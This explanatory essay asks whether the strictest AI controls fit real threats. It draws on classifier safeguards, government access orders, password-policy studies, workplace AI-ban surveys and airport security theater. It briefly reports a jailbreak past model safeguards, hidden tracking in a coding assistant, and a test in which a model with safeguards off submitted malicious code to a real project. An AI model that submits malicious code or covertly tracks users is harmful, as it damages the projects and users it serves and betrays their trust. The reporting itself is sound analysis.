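# Choosing the strictest AI controls as a display of responsibility

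## What it means for a restriction to fit the threat

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence must decide who may use a system, for what, and which requests it will answer. A control, or restriction, is any measure that limits one of these, from a log of what users type to a total ban. Maximal restriction means choosing the strictest available control without checking how well it matches the danger. Some organizations then present the strictness itself as a sign of responsibility.

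Sometimes a ban fits the threat because nothing milder would work, so not every ban is an example of maximal restriction. Distinguishing the two requires some vocabulary, much of it from computer security, and some knowledge of who makes these decisions.

### Who decides, and between what

The decision may lie with the developer that releases a model, the organization that adopts it, or a government that limits it.

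Developers have the widest choice of restrictions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, released in stages, hosted on the developer's servers, offered through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests), downloadable, and fully open. While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor how people use it, limit the number of requests and cut off a user. Once people can download it, they can disable its content filters, and the developer will struggle even to notice misuse. A restricted release may also be less restricted than it looks. In 2022 Stability AI meant to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the weights leaked after 12 days. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that the release decision only partly determines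 who can use a model, because a simple user interface can put both open and closed models within reach of malicious people with few computer skills.

Several controls can apply to one model at once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, safeguards block or limit what Fable will do in risky areas, while Mythos is available only to organizations that the company has vetted. By default, Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

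In principle, developers apply stricter controls to more dangerous systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the frameworks in which they commit to doing this. Naver, a South Korean company, deploys low-risk systems and monitors them afterwards. Where it has identified a risk, it either limits the system to authorized users or withholds it until more safeguards are in place. It does not deploy high-risk systems at all. These frameworks seldom quantify the risk that triggers each step, which leaves developers a good deal of discretion.

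An organization that adopts AI usually cannot change the model, but it can decide which products staff may use and what data they may enter. The US Senate's chief information officer approved three AI products for use with Senate data in a memo that 404 Media published in full in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. An AI governance board supported the choice, according to official testimony to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

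Governments can override developers' decisions about access. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later and also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would give government a permanent role by having regulators, instead of developers, run tiers of access based on the user's purpose.

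### The threat model and the two errors

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause which harm, by what route, and how likely and how bad that harm is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses threat models to address deliberate misuse. Analysts write realistic descriptions of the most plausible paths to severe harm, specifying the kind of attacker, the model capabilities used, and the amount of damage. Testers then check whether the model has those capabilities. If it does, the company adds controls to counter the dangers the analysts described. These can include monitoring, training the model to refuse, or restricting access to vetted users. A "red team" then tries to defeat the controls.

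*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as common threat models among large AI developers. Most organizations that adopt AI face more ordinary dangers, often without any attacker, and may do better to start from the data they want to protect. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describe this approach as a form of risk assessment that models attack and defense for selected data within a system.

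A control fits the threat to the degree that it stops the harms in the threat model without blocking harmless use. It can fail by blocking a harmless request or use (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a false negative, or missed harm).

Reducing either error tends to increase the other, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) openly describes how the company traded one for the other. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, checks requests and sends the ones it flags to a less capable model. Harmful and harmless biology look alike. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic therefore had the classifier also catch requests that were very probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. At launch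 the margin was so wide that the classifier stopped almost all biology queries. The company knew that this would produce many false positives and accepted them because a single missed harm might be catastrophic.

Nobody can judge whether a restriction fits the threat without a threat model, as the June order shows. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If so, the order took a product away from a very large number of people and did little to reduce the threat. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and the officials may have had a threat model they did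 not disclose.

### Why strictness and fit are separate scales

A stricter control prevents more uses of an AI system, but those may not be the uses that pose the threat.

Suppose a hospital fears that patient records will leak to outside AI companies. It can ban all AI, or it can approve one tool and block patient data from entering it. The numbers below are invented to compare these options. In one week, staff want AI help with 1,000 tasks, 100 of which involve patient records.

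| Control | Leaks (missed harms) | Harmless tasks blocked (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 |
| Approved tool, patient data blocked | 10 | 45 |
| Total ban, but 3 in 10 tasks go ahead on personal phones | 30 | 630 |
| Total ban that everybody obeys | 0 | 900 |

If the hospital can achieve only the leaky ban, the approved tool is better because it results in fewer leaks and prevents far fewer harmless tasks. The leaky ban is then a dominated control, meaning that some available alternative is better on safety or usefulness and no worse on the other. Although the ban is stricter, it is the worse choice even for a hospital that cares only about leaks.

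The ban that everybody obeys prevents ten more leaks than the approved tool but blocks 855 more harmless tasks, so neither dominates the other. Both lie on the safety-usefulness frontier, the set of controls for which no available alternative is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Choosing between them takes a value judgment. The ban is worth choosing over the approved tool only if the hospital would give up about 86 harmless tasks to prevent one leak, which it might for psychiatric records. Having no rule also lies on the frontier, since nothing can block fewer than zero harmless tasks, so being on the frontier doesn't make a control a good choice.

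The word "available" matters in these definitions because the alternatives to a restriction can change. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, and it says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. By August 2026 it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which removed about 85% of the biology-related blocks in the company's tests. The old filter could then be compared with one that blocked far less. Whether the new filter dominates the old one also depends on how much harmful use each misses. Anthropic reports only that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, and gives no rate for either version.

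### Three tests of fit

Real organizations rarely have a table like the hospital's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little evidence on how safeguards perform across real uses. Without such data, people usually have to argue about fit indirectly, mainly by answering three questions.

If a looser control would stop the same harms, the extra strictness adds no protection. Hospitals use looser controls than a ban. University Hospitals of Liverpool Group, in England, approved a single chat tool and told staff not to enter patient or confidential information (*Copilot Chat launches*). The Kansas Health Institute's *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) allows tools that the hospital licenses and manages, and keeps hospital data out of personal accounts unless the hospital explicitly approves. USA Health, a US hospital system, lets staff upload patient information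 to an AI service if the service has already signed a privacy contract known as a business associate agreement. These policies show that alternatives to a ban exist, but not how many leaks each one prevents.

One test of whether a restriction fits the threat is whether it would change if the threat did. CUIMC, Columbia University's medical center, publishes a table showing which edition of each AI tool staff may use with each class of data, so permission depends on how sensitive the data is. If a hospital would keep its ban even for a model running on its own machines, from which no record could reach an outside company, then leaks cannot be the reason for the ban. The hospital may have some other worry, such as bad medical advice, but that calls for its own threat model and control. Health New Zealand, the national health service, has a separate rule for each worry, according to Digital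 Watch's *Health New Zealand issues guidance on use of generative AI*. Staff may not put confidential information into unapproved tools, and they may not use such tools for clinical decisions.

To fit the threat, a restriction has to cover the most likely route to harm, which in a hospital may well be an overworked employee using a free chatbot. EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* reports a December 2025 survey of 518 health care providers and administrators, in which 17% admitted to using unapproved AI tools and about one in ten had used one for direct patient care. The survey is better evidence that this route exists than of how much data leaks through it, because using an unapproved tool doesn't necessarily leak a record and people tend to under-report their own rule-breaking. A hospital that only blocks AI websites on its own network leaves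 the route open to anyone with a phone. One Health New Zealand manager tried to close it by threatening to discipline mental health staff in a single district if they wrote clinical notes with free tools. The staff's union replied, in Scoop's *Threats Won't Fix Health NZ's AI Problem, Investment Will*, that they use these tools because of their workload, which the threat does nothing to reduce.

### A case where a total ban passes

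A ban can still be justified after asking these questions. One example is a rule that nobody may send anything from a classified military network to an AI service outside it.

A looser control would not stop the same harms. A filter on outgoing requests would miss some secrets, and nobody can take back a secret once it has been sent. Vetting users would not help much either, because a trustworthy officer who pastes in the wrong paragraph does the same damage as a spy. The rule also blocks the request itself, which is the route that matters.

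The rule varies with the threat. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its list of AI tools approved for unclassified work. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* also announces deals with eight companies to run their systems inside classified networks, including networks that handle secret data (Breaking Defense, 2026).

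A ban on outside services therefore fits the threat. A ban on all AI in the same building would be harder to justify, because the department has found a way to use AI that keeps the data inside, and it considers this safe enough. It could be wrong about the safety. Its announcement includes figures on how many people use its AI platform (over 1.3 million in five months) but none on security.

### Rival explanations

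Knowing that a strict control fails these tests is not enough to tell why an organization chose it. The organization may want to display responsibility, and outsiders can see a ban more easily than a well-tuned filter. If the display does little or nothing for safety, it is security theater. The organization may want to comply, or appear to comply, with a law or norm that auditors check by looking for written policies. It may fear liability if it expects courts to punish it more readily for allowing a harm than for withholding a benefit. The managers who approve the tool may be protecting themselves, because they would be blamed for a leak and get little credit for the hours saved. The organization may be guarding against a harm so large and uncertain that preventing it is worth accepting many false positives. Or it may lack a finer control, as Anthropic says it did when it launched Fable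 5.

Several of these can be true of the same ban, and the last two need not involve any mistake. Calling maximal restriction a bias means claiming that organizations systematically restrict more than their own aims warrant. To support that claim, the evidence would have to show that better-fitting controls were available, that the people deciding could have known about them, and that organizations err mostly by restricting too much. A collection of ill-fitting bans would not be enough, because organizations also make the opposite error and let through harms that a modest control would have stopped.

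## Whether strict rules follow real threats

If organizations chose controls based on the harms each would stop, the strictest rules would mostly appear where the danger is greatest. Researchers can check this more easily for website passwords than for AI because an outsider can read a site's password rule and score it, but the results apply to AI only by analogy.

### Password rules at 75 websites

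In *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, Florêncio and Herley (2010) compared the password rules of 75 websites. They drew sites from several bands of a traffic ranking, then added large US banks and brokerages, the ten largest US universities, ten leading computer science departments and the ten busiest .gov sites. Where they could, they opened an account and tested for the weakest password the site would accept. Otherwise they relied on published rules.

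Each password rule's score is based on the weakest password it allowed. The score, in bits, is N × log₂ C, where N is the minimum length and C is the number of characters in the smallest set a user may draw on. A site that accepts six digits scores 6 × log₂ 10, or about 19.9 bits. A site that requires eight characters with capitals, small letters and digits scores 8 × log₂ 62, or about 47.6 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible passwords, so someone trying every combination would face about 218 million times as many at the second site.

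The median was 19.9 bits for .com sites, 31.0 for financial sites, 43.7 for .edu sites and 47.6 for .gov sites. The typical government site therefore had much stricter requirements than the typical financial site.

Florêncio and Herley then looked for a threat that could explain the gap. They considered the size of the site, because an attacker who tries one common password on millions of accounts does best against the largest sites. They also considered the value of what the accounts protect and how often criminals attack. They estimated the frequency of attacks from a 2009 count of phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over their passwords. None of these factors explained why some sites were so much stricter than others.

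| Site | What an attacker might be drawn to | Minimum strength (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 400 million users | 19.9 |
| Fidelity | $1.4 trillion in assets | 19.9 |
| PayPal | Most phished site on the list (32,205 attacks) | 26.6 |
| Arizona State University | 51,200 undergraduates | 47.6 |
| USAJobs, the federal jobs site | Job seekers' accounts | 52.7 |

Sites that had to pay for a break-in themselves weren't stricter either. US banks bear most of the loss from unauthorized transfers, yet their rules were looser than universities' rules.

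Sites that had to compete harder for users did have looser rules. Median strictness was 19.9 bits at sites that accepted advertising and 41.4 at those that did not. It was 19.9 where users could easily have switched to another site and 41.5 where they could not. With the busiest sites excluded, the median was 28.8 bits at sites that paid Google to advertise their own name and 41.4 at the rest.

"Where Do Security Policies Come From?" concludes that websites with strict password rules face no greater threats than others but lose less when the rules inconvenience users. Most organizations employ security staff who ask for stricter rules. At Amazon, a customer who forgets a password may not buy anything, so somebody in the company has a reason to object. A student at Ohio State cannot switch to another university's website, so the university loses little from a clumsy password rule and the security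 staff get their way.

The extra strictness might still provide some protection. If a site locks an account for a day after three wrong guesses, an attacker who keeps trying for a century gets about 110,000 guesses, enough to try 11% of all six-digit PINs. Longer passwords add little protection against this kind of attack. They help more if someone steals the site's file of scrambled passwords, because the thief can then guess as fast as a computer allows. Florêncio and Herley reply that strict sites are burdening their users to guard against the chance that the site will fail to protect its own file.

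In one of their cases, a company tightened a rule after an incident that the new rule would not have prevented. An attacker stole 32 million passwords that RockYou had stored in plain text. RockYou then required longer and more varied passwords, although the attacker had obtained complex passwords as easily as "abcdef".

### How much the password study proves

Seventy-five sites is a small sample, and some groups have ten members or fewer. The score is also crude. The authors concede that "hwlbzu" is probably a safer password than "Pa$$w0rd", though the rule behind "hwlbzu" scores only 28 bits and the rule behind "Pa$$w0rd" scores 52. Errors like that could hide small differences, but the gap between 19.9 and 47.6 is large. More seriously, the score covers only one of several controls. PayPal could accept weak passwords partly because it had lockouts and fraud detection, and a site without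 them might have needed a stricter rule.

The study's evidence on asset values is also weaker than its summary suggests. Among the seven financial firms whose assets it lists, those with more assets mostly had stricter rules. Bank of America, Chase and Citibank held the most and required 41.0, 36.2 and 31.0 bits, while Vanguard and PayPal, near the bottom, required 26.6. Fidelity is the main exception. Seven firms are too few to prove much, but strictness may rise with asset value within a sector even if it doesn't across sectors.

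It is harder to establish that insulation explains strict rules than that strictness has no link to threats. The sites that sell advertising are largely the ones whose users can leave, while nearly all the universities and government bodies sell no advertising and have users who can't leave. Anything else that separates public bodies from companies would produce the same pattern. The exceptions don't settle the question. The University of Phoenix, a for-profit university that has to attract students, required 36.2 bits, below the 44.5 median for large universities, but the University of Minnesota required slightly less. USAJobs was among the strictest of all, although it is classed as a site whose users have a choice.

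Official guidelines are another plausible explanation for the strict rules. Florêncio and Herley themselves note that government and university sites may have felt more pressure to follow password guidelines from the Defense Department or from NIST, the US standards agency. The two explanations can both be true, since an agency that lost money on every failed login would have had more reason to resist the guidelines.

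### NIST changes its mind about password rules

Florêncio and Herley cited the 2006 edition of NIST's guidance as a possible source of pressure. NIST later advised against two of the most familiar password rules: composition rules, which require a mixture of character types, and forced periodic changes. In the forum thread *NIST to forbid requirement of specific passwords character composition*, one commenter quotes the guidance as saying that sites "SHOULD NOT" impose either rule, wording it has included since at least 2017. NIST uses that phrase to discourage a practice without prohibiting it.

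NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed the phrase to "SHALL NOT" for both rules. An organization that keeps either one no longer conforms to the guideline, although it must still force a password change when there is evidence of compromise. The revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments, according to NIST (2025).

Other requirements in the new edition are strict. A password must have at least 15 characters when it is the only protection. By Florêncio and Herley's formula, a 15-character minimum that permits all-digit passwords comes to 49.8 bits, slightly more than the .gov median they criticized. The minimum falls to eight characters, or 26.6 bits, when the user must also prove identity in a second way. Sites must also reject common and previously stolen passwords and limit failed attempts.

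NIST explains some of these choices in terms of a particular attack. It says a very long list of forbidden passwords adds little because the limit on failed attempts already stops an online attacker from making many guesses. The revision therefore supports the complaint that composition rules were a poor fit, but not the idea that a government site should have been as lax as Facebook. It also doesn't explain why so many sites adopted the rules.

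### How many employers ban AI

Surveys on AI at work give figures for restriction that range from 6% to 97%. Much of that spread comes from differences in their questions.

The lowest figure for bans, 6%, comes from academics with no security product to sell. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys about AI chatbots to Danish employment records. In the 2024 survey of workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, 43% said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them, and 6% said it prohibited them, according to RFBerlin's summary of the research, which has the same title. *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reported that in an earlier survey of 100,000 workers, employers' restrictions often held people back from using ChatGPT. Restrictions may have eased between the two surveys, or workers may count many things short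 of a ban as restrictions.

Similarly, when the accounting firm EisnerAmper surveyed 1,017 US desk workers with degrees, 11% said their employer blocked ChatGPT and other public models (Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned*). Everyone in the sample had worked with AI in the past year, so the survey probably missed some people whose employers had successfully kept them from using it.

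*Companies block GenAI but workers still use it* (BetaNews, 2025) reports that 97% of companies "block or restrict" generative AI, based on a survey of 1,000 executives by Fortanix, a security vendor. The phrase covers both companies that ban every chatbot and companies that only tell staff not to enter customer records. Two-thirds of the respondents said they used generative AI for work, which suggests that most of these restrictions were not bans.

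In 2023 BlackBerry, which sells security software, surveyed 2,000 technology decision-makers in eight countries. Three-quarters said their organizations were either imposing bans on ChatGPT and similar tools or still considering them (Tech Newsday's *Many organizations want to limit employee access to AI, survey shows* (2023)). The most common reason was risk to data security and privacy, at 67%, followed by risk to corporate reputation, at 57%. A company can model the threat of data loss, but concern about reputation is more ambiguous, because the company may fear the scandal that follows a leak or may simply want to be seen as careful.

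Since then, more organizations have permitted generative AI. ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and privacy, polls its field every year. In 2023, 28% of organizations expressly permitted generative AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI policies are low, use is high, and adversaries are taking advantage* (2023). By 2025 the figure was 59%, up from 42% a year earlier (ISACA's *Digital trust pros say increased AI skills and knowledge needed* (2025)). In Europe it was 82% in February 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *One in three European organisations cannot confirm whether AI-powered attackers have hit* (2026). So at most 18% of those European organizations had a total ban, and the real share is probably lower, because some of that 18% will have said nothing either way.

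Together, these surveys suggest that outright bans are uncommon, perhaps imposed by one in ten employers of office workers or fewer. None of the headline figures is broken down by sector. The bans reported in the news come mostly from banks, technology companies and governments, but reporters also watch those organizations most closely.

### Whether particular bans had a threat behind them

Alibaba banned Anthropic's tools after developers found, at the end of June 2026, that Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, was inspecting users' time zones and network settings and adding subtle markers to what it sent to the company's servers. An Anthropic employee described this as an experiment, begun in March, to catch unauthorized resellers and guard against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers (AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding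 tool, source says* (2026)). Within days, Alibaba told staff to stop using Claude Code from July 10. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes an internal notice that cites "back-door risks" and puts the tool on a list of high-risk software. Alibaba owns Shen's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*.

The threat was real enough to justify some response. A programming assistant can read a company's source code, and Anthropic had put undisclosed tracking into this one. Blocking the tool on office machines addresses that threat directly, but the ban may have gone further. PYMNTS's *Alibaba Blocks Staff From Using Anthropic AI Amid Security Concerns* (2026) cites CNBC's sources as saying that Alibaba told employees to uninstall Anthropic's models and agent products in general and to use its own platform, Qoder. If so, Alibaba was either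 treating Anthropic itself as the danger, which is defensible given the hidden tracking, or taking the chance to promote its own product.

The two companies were also in a dispute. In June Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it had ever detected, and Anthropic's terms forbid Chinese companies from using its models. The tracking was partly meant to catch distillation, so Alibaba had reason to avoid the tool even if its source code was safe. Alibaba's ban did respond to a specific threat, but that threat may not have been the only or main reason for it.

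Other restrictions have little to do with harm. Meta and Microsoft want their employees to stop using Claude so that the companies rely less on other firms' AI, according to *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026). This is an ordinary commercial aim, so counting the restriction as a safety measure would overstate how cautious employers are.

Some organizations restrict AI by the user's role or by the machine it runs on. Goldman Sachs took AI coding agents away from bankers and traders in the autumn of 2026 but let its engineers keep them, months after its technology chief had praised the tools traders were building (State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026)). That would be consistent with concern about people writing software they cannot check, though job title is only a rough guide to who can check it. China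 restricted OpenClaw, an AI agent that manages correspondence and schedules, on government devices while districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies of up to $720,000 to attract developers who build on it (The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026)). These two policies can be consistent, since an agent that reads official correspondence puts more at risk than one that manages a startup's calendar.

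### Organizations that restrict too little

The same surveys contain at least as much evidence of the opposite error. In ISACA's worldwide poll for 2026, which drew more than 3,400 responses, only 38% of organizations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, 30% had a limited one, and 25% had none, although 90% of respondents believed that employees were using AI (ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026)). A study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 (University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025)). Only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study* (2025).

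A missing policy is weak evidence by itself, since a company might block risky websites without writing one. A written policy may also go unread. The answers about stopping an AI system that has gone wrong are stronger evidence, because an organization that cannot do this lacks a basic control regardless of its written policies. In the worldwide poll, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA reported separately that 12% said their organization had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly. Among 681 European respondents, 21% said they could stop a system within half an hour, and 20% did not know who would be accountable if one caused harm (ISACA (2026)).

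ISACA sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits when organizations feel unprepared. Its respondents may also not know what colleagues in other departments could do in an emergency. But these two problems can't explain the whole gap between 12% and a comfortable majority.

The yearly polls also show that the share of organizations expressly permitting generative AI rose from 28% in 2023 to 59% in 2025, while the share with a formal policy rose from 10% to 28%. If organizations had loosened bans because they had found safer ways to use AI, most would presumably have written those methods down. They seem more likely to have been responding to demand from staff and managers, though better privacy terms from suppliers could also have made AI safer to permit.

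Developers and testers can also be too lax. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, lets the company relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test with internet access on and safeguards off, and an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

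Florêncio and Herley's reasoning can explain lax rules as well as strict ones. They observe that when someone breaks into a free email account, the user bears most of the harm and the provider rather little. An organization has a strong incentive to be lax if it bears the inconvenience of strict rules but not the harm from leaks, and to be strict if the reverse is true. A private company that bans AI for its own staff loses working hours to the inconvenience, so it is less insulated than a university is from its students' annoyance. The department that wrote the ban may be much more insulated than the company as a whole.

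### What data would show a link between strictness and threat

Researchers could repeat the password study on AI rules. Many universities, hospitals and public agencies publish theirs, and researchers could grade each rule from no restriction to a total ban. Measuring the threat independently of the rule would be harder. Reasonable measures would include how much confidential data staff handle, how often attackers target the organization, and what it has already lost. Researchers would also need to know who bears the consequences when the tools are unavailable.

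The most useful comparisons would be between organizations that follow the same guidelines and hold similar data, such as a public hospital and a private one in the same country. If threat determines strictness, the two should have similar rules. If insulation matters more, the hospital that loses less from slow work should have stricter rules. Comparing whole sectors would repeat the weakness of the password study, in which public bodies differed from companies in too many ways.

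Researchers could also compare the dates of changes in a few hundred AI policies with events that raise or lower the threat. If organizations are responding to threats, they should tighten their rules after a discovery like the one about Claude Code and loosen them when a supplier offers a version that keeps data on the customer's own machines. If they tighten rules after bad news but never loosen them after good news, that would suggest that something other than the threat is keeping the rules in place.

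Grades and dates would still not show whether the rules fit the threats. To learn that, researchers would have to count the leaks and the blocked harmless tasks under different rules. A total ban would prevent much of this counting because it stops the use that would have shown how risky it was. Many employers could not supply the counts anyway. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which the software vendor AvePoint commissioned, the share of organizations unable to tell whether staff were using unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026.

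## Security theater and restriction as a signal

An organization may also choose a strict rule because other people will see it. In 2003 the security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" for measures that look protective but aren't. He was describing the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, according to *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026). Most of the evidence about security theater therefore comes from airports and applies to AI only by analogy. Two AI models that their developers at first kept from the public, GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, offer more direct evidence.

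### What counts as security theater

*Beyond Fear* (Schneier, 2003) uses a five-step analysis to decide whether a security measure works and justifies its trade-offs. It classes measures that give only an illusion of security as theater. Schneier's later definitions differ slightly. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defines it by purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure", while *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) defines it by effect, as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. Examples in the 2009 essay include the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with no bullets in their guns. The 2009 definition is easier to test because it doesn't require proof of what the designers intended.

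Those troops may still have deterred somebody. Deterrence depends on what attackers believe, so a measure that would fail if tested can protect people as long as attackers don't know that. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation whom Rahmanan interviewed, defends airport screening on this ground. Hijackings of US carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the government introduced universal screening that January. Screening doesn't explain the whole drop, but Price argues that even the primitive security of that time deterred attackers. This kind of defense is hard to refute because nobody can count how many attacks a measure deterred.

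Security theater also differs from honest reassurance. A hospital can calm new parents by telling them how rarely babies are abducted, without pretending that a device is protecting them.

Finally, an ineffective measure may simply be a mistake. The TSA employed more than 2,800 officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The program cost about $878 million from 2007 to 2012, and the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general told Congress that the agency could not show it was cost-effective (Roth, 2015, *TSA*). Government auditors analyzed more than 400 studies and concluded that the signs might not identify dangerous people. Passengers had little reason to notice that officers were watching them for these signs, so a wish to reassure them doesn't explain the program well. In *Rational Astrologies and Security*, Schneier and Kelsey (2025) use the term "rational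 astrology" for something people treat as effective for social or institutional reasons, despite little evidence that it works.

### When theater does some good

The 2007 essay defends security theater when people are more afraid than the danger warrants. Schneier had visited a maternity ward where every baby wore an ankle tag that set off an alarm at the door. About 233 infants had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or about one for every 375,000 births, while infant mortality was one in 145. The tags could do little to make babies safer, but they were cheap, and they calmed mothers whenever a doctor took the baby away for a test. Schneier makes a similar case for tamper-resistant seals on medicine. A poisoner can get through a seal with a syringe, but after well-known poisonings in the 1980s, the seals brought public fear closer to the actual risk, which was minimal.

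Misplaced fear can be dangerous. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* argues that without airport checkpoints many people would not have flown, and driving is more dangerous than flying. But checkpoints can also discourage people from flying. Cornell University researchers estimated in 2007 that a change in TSA procedures in late 2002 cut the number of air travelers by 6%, and that 129 more people died on the roads in three months as a result.

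Schneier still thinks theater is usually a bad trade-off, because it takes up money and time and restricts freedom, and because too much of it makes people feel safer than they are. A ban on AI at work is harder to justify than an ankle tag, because it takes away a tool that employees use, whereas the tag takes nothing from the parents. The ban could also do harm if it reassured managers so much that they stopped checking whether staff were pasting records into chatbots on their phones.

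### What covert tests found at US airports

In 2015, undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, a miss rate of about 96% (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). In one test, an agent set off an alarm, but the screeners who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

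After testers beat the checkpoints in 2013, the TSA's head called them "super terrorists" who knew the agency's procedures and could hide things better than any real attacker. That excuse doesn't apply to the inspector general's 2015 tests. Roth told Congress that the testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, and that the results were consistent at all eight airports. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites an ABC News source who put the failure rate in another round, in 2017, at around 80%. The government classified the results of both rounds, so it's impossible to tell whether the lower figure reflects better screening or easier tests. The TSA was also slow to act on what testers found. According to Rahmanan, a 2019 audit found that it had not formally resolved nine weaknesses from covert tests by September 2018.

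A miss rate of 96% is very bad, but it doesn't prove that the checkpoints were theater. It doesn't count the people whom the checkpoints deterred from trying to smuggle a weapon, or measure whether passengers felt safer. Roth, who had more reason than most to doubt the checkpoint, told Congress that it had no easy substitute. Schneier prefers intelligence and police work, which in 2006 caught the plotters who planned to blow up aircraft with liquid explosives. Roth acknowledged that case but pointed out that intelligence agencies hadn't known about 17 of the 19 hijackers on September 11. If Roth is right, the checkpoint is a reasonable control that the TSA ran badly and should run better.

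In 2017 the political scientists Mark Stewart and John Mueller compared the cost of airport security measures with the lives they save. According to Schneier's *Entries Tagged "security theater"*, a collection of blog posts, they concluded that most of what the US government does either fails to prevent terrorism or costs too much for the security it provides. The usual calculation multiplies the chance of an attack without the measure by the damage the attack would do and by the share of that risk the measure removes. The measure is worth the money if the result exceeds its cost.

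The TSA costs about $8 billion a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a round figure chosen for illustration, the agency would have to prevent 800 deaths a year to pay for itself. That is roughly one September 11 every four years, or somewhat less often if the calculation includes economic damage. The weak point in any such estimate is the chance of an attack without screening, because it depends on how much screening deters attackers, which is part of what the estimate is meant to measure. Individual measures are easier to assess. A TSA working group estimated that ending screening at small airports would save $115 million a year, with a small increase in risk. At $10 million per death, that screening is worth keeping only if it prevents about 12 deaths a year.

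### The rule about shoes

Most US passengers had to take off their shoes at the checkpoint from 2006 until July 8, 2025. The rule came roughly five years after Richard Reid tried to detonate a bomb in his shoes on a flight, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). Its critics had good arguments. Five years is a long time to wait if the threat is urgent. Passengers who paid for PreCheck, a faster screening program, could keep their shoes on, so an attacker who got into the program could avoid the rule. Schneier had also pointed out that terrorists could hide explosives in other clothing.

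Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended the shoes-off rule, saying that better technology and additional layers of screening had made it unnecessary. That would be a sound reason, but the department's inspector general then reported, after undercover tests, that the scanners could not effectively screen shoes, according to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. In April 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA bring the rule back.

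If the inspector general is right, X-raying shoes could have caught bombs that the body scanners would miss, so the best-known example of security theater may have provided some security. The department had also justified ending the shoe rule by promising more "hospitality" and shorter waits, so officials can evidently please an audience by loosening a rule as well as by tightening one.

The limit on liquids looks more like theater. In March 2020 the TSA began allowing 12-ounce bottles of hand sanitizer, although the usual limit was 3.4 ounces and the danger from explosives had not changed. Schneier took this as an admission that the limit had never mattered. The TSA did warn, however, that its staff might have to screen the larger bottles separately.

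### How a restriction can work as a signal

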